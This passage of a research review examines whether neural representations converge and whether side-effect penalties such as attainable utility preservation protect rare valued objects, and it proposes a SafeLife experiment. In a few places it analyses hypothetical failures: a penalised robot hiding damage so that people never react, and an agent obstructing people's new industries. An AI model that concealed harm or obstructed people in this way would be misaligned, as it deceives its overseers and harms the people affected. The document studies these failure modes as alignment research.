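where $p$ is the effective number of dimensions in which a model's representations vary. For pure noise and 1,024 items, this works out at about 0.06 for two models with 64 dimensions, 0.5 for two with 1,024, and 0.8 for two with 4,096. Trained networks concentrate their variation in fewer directions than noise does, so their chance scores are lower, but width can still raise them. Chance agreement on neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

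The rest comes from the models' depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random partner, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this hundreds of times shows what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

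$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.1, but only 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

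How local a neighbourhood is, however, depends on the size of the set. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and Koepke and colleagues found that neighbourhoods at this scale correspond to broad categories. The neighbourhood agreement that remains after the correction is probably the same coarse overlap that remains in the large sets.

### The replies of autumn 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Two models can share many of these links without agreeing on any lengths. The share of common links increased with model size even after the correction,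 which suggests that structure converges globally as well as locally.

They then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a 1% mismatch removed nearly two thirds of the credit, about 6% of the original agreement remained at both scales. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative than the lower score because a stricter test is bound to lower the score.

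In October, Shi and colleagues questioned parts of all these findings. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global structure beyond what the nearest neighbours provide.

They also argue that the collapse in large sets comes partly from holding the number of neighbours fixed. As a set grows, the ten nearest items lie closer to the query, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. In their own experiment, agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, a drop of about a third with each doubling. Each doubling cut agreement by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between two copies of one language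 model trained from different random starts.

This changes the description of the fall more than its implications. Koepke and colleagues had also described the test as increasingly fine-grained, and an impact penalty has to work at that fine scale. For example, it has to distinguish a vase before it cracks from the same vase afterwards, and those two states are very close neighbours.

The more serious challenge is to the claim that global convergence disappears. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed the size of the language model in four families, before and after the Aristotelian correction:

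| Family | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction subtracts a threshold set by the pair of layers that scores highest by chance, which may not be the pair that matches best. In the first three families, the chance score grew at least as fast as the real one. Comparing fixed layers instead left the direction of the corrected trend unchanged in all four families. But normalising the data differently reversed the trend for BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00 at the middle layer, and two of the families contain only three model sizes. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against global convergence, which remains an open question.

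### Which kind of agreement a penalty needs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis without first deciding which differences between two representations to ignore. Convergence on a finite sample is almost trivial if the comparison allows very flexible transformations, but models with different widths and training objectives generally cannot converge if all distances must match.

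The choice is easier for an impact penalty based on latent distance, because the penalty depends on the distances themselves, which neighbour rankings leave out. Suppose that two models both rank the room with the broken vase as the nearest neighbour of the undamaged room, and the room with the laundry moved as the second nearest. The distances are 1 and 2 in model A, and 0.01 and 2 in model B. In the laundry example, the penalty weight must then exceed 5 to protect the vase with model A and 500 with model B, so a designer who tuned the weight on model A could leave the vase unprotected with model B.

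Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that each object has a small set of attributes, such as "fragile" and "blue", and that every good model represents an object by adding up one direction for each of its attributes. Objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in every model. The distances vary because the weight each attribute gets depends on the model's design and training. On this account, even if two models both represent "broken", one may give it far less weight.

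### Shared categories and particular objects

These representations mostly share information about types of object. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 162 vision models on 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke down each model's image similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models.

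When people looked at the photographs that scored highest on a widely shared dimension, they could usually see what the photographs had in common, most often a category such as animals or food. They couldn't interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The more widely models shared a dimension, the more of its variation followed the object's category (a rank correlation of 0.63). In the least shared dimensions, about 71% of the variation was between photographs of objects in the same category.

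A cracked vase and an intact one belong to the same category, and differences within a category are what models' representations share least. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its overall similarities as the shared ones did. Each model may well represent the crack in its own way, so low agreement between models does not prove that any of them has lost it. But any reason to expect a particular robot to represent the crack has to come from that robot's training, because convergence among other models does not show that it will.

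Agreement between models may also be weak evidence that they preserve variables that vary little. Herbst and colleagues removed the directions in which the representations varied least and found that agreement between image and text models stayed the same or slightly improved until they had discarded more than half of the variance. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120. Whether a vase is intact probably accounts for little of the variance in photographs, because vases are almost always intact.

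Models also agree less on rarer words. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models and text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 from most to least frequent. Agreement fell roughly linearly with $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The shortfall for a word 100 times rarer is thus about ten times as large. The pattern held for nouns alone and for words that every model treats as a single unit. Pairs of models also agreed more when both had trained on more data, which supports the argument from scale, although none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters. Here too, more data helps with types of thing but not with an individual object, such as a particular brooch.

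### Agreement through shared omission

High agreement can also mean that two models have left out the same thing. If each encoder maps an intact vase and a broken one to the same latent state, swapping the vases changes no distances or neighbour lists in either model. Their agreement score can still be perfect, even though neither model represents whether the vase is broken.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the models that predicted energies best had similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another, as we would expect if better models converge on the truth. On large molecules unlike the training data, almost all the models did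 badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information as one another. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a common but incomplete representation, whose form depended mainly on the design of the network.

Global measures of similarity were higher on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials. Neighbour agreement was lower on the molecules, so it was the better warning in this case, but it can't detect an omission that leaves the neighbour lists alike. It is more reliable to measure accuracy as well as agreement, since models that agree and are accurate about something are less likely to share a blind spot about it. For side effects, this means testing accuracy on the vase itself. Shared blind spots are most concerning for damage, which recordings of ordinary homes rarely contain.

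Models can also have similar representations for reasons largely unrelated to the world they describe. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high similarity between language models on ordinary sentences may come from overlapping words rather than the words' combined meaning. "The robot moved the vase and broke the lamp" and "the robot moved the lamp and broke the vase" contain the same words but describe different damage.

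Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the corresponding problem in philosophy. If a state occurs whenever a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light, correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. The ambiguity remains even if two models share the state. Similarly, if a house's heating and its indicator light always agree in the training data, correlation alone does not settle which of them a model's state represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the system uses such a state.

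### Comparisons with human judgements

For side effects, agreement between a robot and its owner matters more than agreement between two networks. Researchers usually test how well people and models agree by showing people three pictures of objects and asking which is the odd one out. From many answers, they can estimate how similar people consider any two objects and compare this with the distance between those objects in a model's representation.

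Making vision models larger seems to do little to bring their representations closer to people's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that training data and objectives strongly predicted how well a model's similarities matched people's, while size and architecture had minimal effect. Among language models, those trained to follow instructions do particularly well. The paper adds that few studies have separated these influences systematically, so the result could change for models much larger than those compared.

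Mahner and colleagues found that models with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgements and activity in a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. This is the best evidence here for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it connects what models share with one another to what they share with people. But model size, performance, training objective, data and architecture all failed to explain which models had more of these dimensions, so the finding gives designers no obvious way to get more of them.

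Training on human answers has a clearer effect. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), the distances between 1,854 objects in one vision model typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5 with those in another. Linearly transforming each model's features to fit people's odd-one-out choices made the models much more alike. However, a linear transformation can only reweight and mix what a latent state already contains, so it could strengthen a faint trace of the vase's condition but not restore one that the encoder had discarded.

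The questions are also about types of object. Shown an intact vase, the same vase with a crack, and a dog, almost anyone would pick the dog as the odd one out. Training on such answers would tend to keep a model's representations of the two vases close together, but an impact penalty needs them far apart. It would be more useful to show people pictures of the same room before and after an accident and ask how much the change matters to the person who lives there.

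## Whether protecting many goals protects what people value

Asking people how much a change matters works only for changes that somebody has thought to show them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to do without such questions by measuring how much a change raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals other than its task. For example, a robot that smashes a vase can no longer do well at any goal that requires the vase. If enough goals depend on the things people value, penalizing changes in ability would protect those things without anyone naming them. Wentworth has argued that natural abstractions explain why this might happen.

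### Measuring change by what the agent could still do

Designers give the agent $n$ auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. For goal number $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued only that goal, as well as possible. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the penalised reward as

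$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n}{n}, \qquad \Delta_i = |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the average change in the agent's prospects, and gains count as much as losses. A robot would pay for breaking its own arm, but also for taking over the building's power supply, which would help with almost any goal.

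An agent that compares each action with doing nothing may conclude, while driving a car, that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*).

One attraction of AUP is that it charges little for changes the agent can easily undo. Suppose that the agent can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, in at most $k$ steps each way. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable totals from the two states differ by at most

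$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, if the robot moves a chair that it can put back in five steps, the total discounted reward it can earn changes by at most 4.7 out of a possible 33.3. Permanent damage can reduce that total by up to 33.3, but has no effect on it if none of the auxiliary goals requires the broken object.

An auxiliary goal can also protect things it doesn't mention. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to keep the hall light on, for one point per step. The bulb will fail in 50 steps, and the robot needs a ladder to replace it. If the robot breaks the ladder, the light stays on until the bulb fails, but the robot loses every point after step 50, a discounted total of $0.97^{50} \times 33.3$, or about 7.3. The goal therefore protects the ladder, much as a JEPA model may keep a traffic light in its representation because a cyclist depends on it. The goal doesn't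 protect a brooch in a drawer, because the light doesn't depend on the brooch.

This protection works only if the robot estimates $Q_i$ from a description of the house that includes the ladder. If it uses a latent state that records only whether the light is on, breaking the ladder changes neither that state nor the penalty.

### The argument from distant goals

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview from 2022, the host Daniel Filan asked whether AUP and natural abstractions were only superficially similar. Wentworth answered that they were directly related, for these reasons:

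- In a large world, most things are far away.
- Most goals therefore mainly concern things that are far away.
- Such goals depend on what happens here only through the information that travels that far, which is what natural abstractions summarise.
- Averaging over many goals therefore picks out natural abstractions.

The step about information is nearly true by definition. If two versions of a room have exactly the same effects on everything outside it, now and later, neither is better for any goal about the outside.

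Whether most goals concern distant things depends on how designers choose the goals. Suppose a world has 1,000 houses and each goal concerns the contents of one house chosen at random. For any given house, about 999 goals in 1,000 concern other houses. A fire that may spread or a fault in the power grid affects many of those goals, as Wentworth's argument predicts, but damage to a ring in a drawer affects at most about one goal in 1,000. An average over goals therefore responds less to local damage when more of the world is far away, which is a problem for anyone who wants to protect the ring.

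When the penalty averages changes across many goals, preventing damage to just one of them requires a large penalty weight. Suppose the laundry robot's shortcut saves five points and there are 1,000 auxiliary goals. If the shortcut causes a power cut that changes 900 goals by one point each, the penalty is $0.9\lambda$, and any weight above about 5.6 prevents it. If the shortcut instead loses a ring needed for only one goal, changing that goal by one point, the penalty is $0.001\lambda$, and the weight has to exceed 5,000. At that weight, an action that changes every goal by a thousandth of a point also incurs a penalty of about five points, which may stop the robot from moving a chair.

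A household robot's actions barely change its ability to achieve goals in other houses, so goals about those houses add almost nothing to the penalty for any action, and the designer can raise $\lambda$ to compensate. What the penalty protects then depends on how many goals happen to concern the objects in this particular house, and distance no longer explains it. Wentworth's argument fits a very powerful agent better, because such an agent's actions could affect its ability to achieve goals almost everywhere.

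A variable can also be a natural abstraction but matter to very few goals. Filan described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that each signal is a natural abstraction within the region it reaches. Goals about places a signal never reaches don't depend on that signal.

AUP has another gap that the argument from distance doesn't address. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. These are a reasonable stand-in for people's options when the agent and people need the same things, such as electricity and a house that is still standing. But a staircase that becomes unsafe for an elderly resident may make no difference to a robot that can still climb it.

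Wentworth thought that AUP "would more or less work" for stopping an AI from messing up the rest of the world, but he also thought such an AI couldn't do much of interest. If someone asked it for a material that takes enormous amounts of energy to make, it would make as little as possible and try to stop people from building new industries on the material, because that would be a large impact too.

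### How likely it is that valued things are natural abstractions

Wentworth's argument helps people only if the things they value are among the abstractions it picks out. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. His main evidence was that networks trained for prediction often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody told them what a tree is.

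He later said the figure was for a different claim, that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He would now give that claim a probability of at least 85%. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

AUP relies only on the claim about things, so Wentworth's higher figure is the relevant one. AUP penalises both good and bad changes to whatever its goals depend on, so it can protect a tree without information about whether people like trees. This is an advantage over methods that have to learn human values.

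However, the 85% figure is about concepts, not about how many goals depend on each object. Wentworth's examples in the interview are trousers, windows and trees, which he contrasts with fluctuations in quantum fields. He is surely right that people care about objects of roughly that size. But a letter is as large and solid as many things that affect whole cities, and burning it may matter to only one person. Someone could accept the figure and still expect AUP to ignore the letter.

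### A grave, a letter, a beetle and a bruise

A robot could level a grave to make room for a path. Most goals don't depend on the grave itself, and level ground may even be more useful for them. Protecting many goals protects the grave only because people know about it. Relatives visit it, the cemetery keeps a register, and neighbours would call the police. If the robot levelled the grave, people would be less willing to help it or even to leave it switched on, and nearly every goal depends on their cooperation. This protection weakens as people forget the grave. An unmarked grave from 200 years ago gets almost none, although many people would still object to disturbing it.

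Fewer goals depend on a private letter. If only the writer and the recipient know what it says, burning it changes almost nothing for anyone else. Burning a will could affect many goals, because the will may decide who owns a house. Yet the two documents could look the same to a camera and lie in the same drawer. AUP also has no direct way to count a breach of privacy as harm. A robot that reads the letter aloud leaves the paper intact and loses none of its own options.

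People want to protect a rare species partly because it is rare, but its rarity also means that few goals depend on it. Losing a common bee that pollinates crops would affect farmers, shops and consumers. A beetle species that lives on a single hillside has little effect on anything else because its population is so small. Its extinction would be permanent, so any goal that requires the beetle would lose all its value, but a random set of goals is unlikely to include one. The beetle might also yield a drug one day, which would matter to many goals. With $\gamma = 0.97$, though, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5% of its full value, so such a distant benefit would hardly affect the penalty.

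The hardest case is an injury that leaves no record. Suppose the robot closes a door on a resident's hand while nobody is watching, and the bruise heals within a week. Because the damage is temporary and few of the robot's goals depend on her hand, AUP penalizes it much as it would moving a chair and putting it back. But the pain was bad while it lasted, and her recovery doesn't undo it. During that week the injury also affected nearly everything she wanted to do. A penalty based on the robot's options might miss this harm, which a penalty based on her options would have counted.

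| What the robot damages | Many goals depend on it if | Only a few people's goals depend on it if |
|---|---|---|
| A grave | Relatives, records and laws still protect it | Everyone has forgotten who lies there |
| A private letter | It settles ownership or proves a crime | It matters only to the person who kept it |
| A rare species | Other species or industries need it | It lives in one place and affects little else |
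| An unrecorded injury | It stops the person from doing work others need | It hurts and then heals |

In several of these cases, AUP protects the thing only because people would react to losing it. This gives the robot an incentive to hide the damage, because its penalty is lower if people never find out and so don't react.

### One auxiliary goal from one number

AUP has been tested once under extreme compression. Earlier experiments used grids with dozens of states, where a program could calculate the exact value of many random goals. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, and gave the agent a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had produced from random play.

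Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around the grid, creating and removing cells. Depending on the task, it earns points for building patterns on marked squares or for clearing away red cells. The levels also contain green patterns that earn nothing. Many are fragile, so removing one cell can make others die. The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

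Turner and colleagues trained the penalised agent in three stages:

1. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, usually across eight levels. An autoencoder learned to compress each view of the game, first shrunk and reduced to brightness values, to a single number.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward, so the auxiliary goal was to make it as high as possible over time. Nobody had chosen what it should represent. Over a million steps, a second network learned to estimate $Q$ for this goal.
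3. A new agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The weight $\lambda$ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, because with a high weight from the start the agent would have learned to do nothing.

They also tried a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighted sum of the shrunken image's brightness values, without an autoencoder. The table gives side effects as a share of those caused by an agent trained the same way without a penalty.

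| Task | Goal from the autoencoder | Goal from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Similar to a second unpenalised agent |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Slightly worse than the autoencoder |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |

The penalised agent also did its tasks well. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two of them, including 11% more on the task with randomly appearing cells. It matched the unpenalised agent at removing red cells and did worse on the building task with more green cells. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning as well as restraining its behaviour.

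With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level, the agent caused even fewer side effects on two of the tasks where nothing else moved. But it earned less reward on those tasks, and it usually earned none once other cells appeared at random. Like any penalty that compares the present with the start, this one penalized the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

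These figures are tentative because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and the results varied between randomly generated sets of levels. In separate runs on the easiest building task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 27.8%.

### Why a longer summary did worse

Turner and colleagues also trained autoencoders that compressed each view to a summary of 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and used random weighted sums of those numbers as auxiliary rewards. In most settings, longer summaries tended to lead to worse side effects.

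They attribute this to the goals based on longer summaries being harder to learn. The network probably estimated $Q$ poorly for these goals, and a penalty based on poor estimates is mostly noise. For example, suppose that a harmful action truly changes $Q$ by 0.2 and a harmless one by 0. With perfect estimates, the penalties differ by 0.2 before weighting. If each estimated change instead has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the average penalty is 0.798 for the harmless action and 0.814 for the harmful one, because the penalty takes absolute values. The difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.016, and most of the penalty applies to any action, whether or not it is harmful.

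So the result is evidence that an agent needs auxiliary goals it can learn with the training available, not that a shorter summary contains what matters. As the number of levels grew, agents with one-number summaries earned less reward, perhaps because one number could not describe so many different boards. When every game took place on a new level, a summary of 16 numbers still showed promise, reducing side effects without lowering the reward.

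The number of goals had a surprising effect too. In the small grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, and one environment needed about five. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, while four or eight did poorly. Wentworth's argument relies on averaging over many goals, so this experiment gives it little direct support. (Badly learned goals may again be the cause, and the researchers say they don't fully understand the result.)

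### What one number could protect

Turner and colleagues' explanation is that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve many kinds of goals. If the agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, a single goal can represent the rest. A crude summary could then protect variables that it doesn't encode individually, as the goal about the hall light protects the ladder.

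This is plausible because only the autoencoder worked from small images without colour. All the other learning used the game's full internal description of the board, so the network that estimated $Q$ could respond to green cells even if the auxiliary reward didn't distinguish them. The result is also compatible with the proof that no penalty can separate states that an encoder merges, because SafeLife compressed the board to define the goal but not to estimate $Q$. A robot that plans entirely in a compressed latent state would have a harder problem.

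A less encouraging reading is that green cells were unusually easy to protect. Wainwright and Eckersley designed the game so that green patterns often touch or interweave with patterns the agent must build or remove. An agent moving at random would come across them constantly. They obey the same rules as every other live cell, and disturbing one can change its neighbours. Almost any goal about the board could therefore depend on them to some extent. If this is the whole explanation, AUP protected the green cells for the same reason it would protect a house's electricity supply, and the result is weak evidence that it would protect a brooch.

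The random-weights goal partly fits both readings. It cut side effects by 48% on one task, so even a nearly arbitrary goal can help. But not every goal represents the other goals, since this one didn't help at all on the red-cell task.

### Work since 2025

Little work since 2025 seems to combine side-effect penalties with learned, compressed representations. The closest may be *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), in which an agent estimates the value of states in imagined situations and uses the estimates to penalise harmful actions. The penalty, like AUP's, compares each action with doing nothing for one step, but it applies only to harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the learned values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.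 Neither paper tests whether a goal drawn from a compressed representation protects something rare that nothing else depends on.

### An experiment with rare, isolated objects

SafeLife could provide that test with fairly small changes. Its level generator lets researchers control how common each type of cell is, and they can build fences from regularly spaced walls that stop changes from spreading. They could add a small purple pattern to stand for an heirloom. The task reward would ignore it, as it ignores green cells. Four groups of agents would then train on different sets of levels:

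| | Removing it disturbs nearby patterns | Removing it affects nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| **In every training level** | Common and connected | Common and isolated |
| **In 1 training level in 100** | Rare and connected | Rare and isolated |

The agents need a reason to damage the purple pattern, or a good score will show only that they never went near it. In every test level, the pattern should block the shortest route to the exit, with a detour of about ten steps around it. Nothing but the exit should lie behind the pattern. If damaging it also opened a route to somewhere useful, that would change what the agent could achieve later and make the result harder to interpret. The test should use levels that the agents have never played, unlike Turner and colleagues' main comparison.

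Suppose unpenalised agents destroy the pattern in 80% of test levels. If a crude goal protects things in general, AUP should reduce this by roughly as much in all four groups, perhaps to about 32%, which would match its performance on the task with randomly appearing cells. If green cells were safe only because they were common and connected, the figure should fall for a common, connected pattern but stay near 80% for a rare, isolated one. Results from the other two groups would indicate whether rarity or isolation leaves the pattern unprotected. With 100 test levels per group, the difference between 80% and 32% would far exceed chance variation between levels. Variation between training runs is likely to be a bigger problem, so each group would need many separately trained agents.

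One control should use a penalty of the same average size from a network with random weights. This penalty contains no information about any goal. If it protects the pattern equally well, AUP works by making agents generally reluctant to act.

Another version should estimate $Q$ from the autoencoder's output alone, without access to the full board. This is closer to how a robot plans inside a learned world model. If the output is identical with and without the purple pattern, the proof about merged states already shows that AUP will give the pattern no protection. If the output differs slightly, the experiment would measure how much protection remains. Repeating it with summaries of 1, 16 and 64 numbers, and training each $Q$ network until its estimates were equally accurate, would separate the benefit of a more detailed representation from the difficulty of learning its goals.
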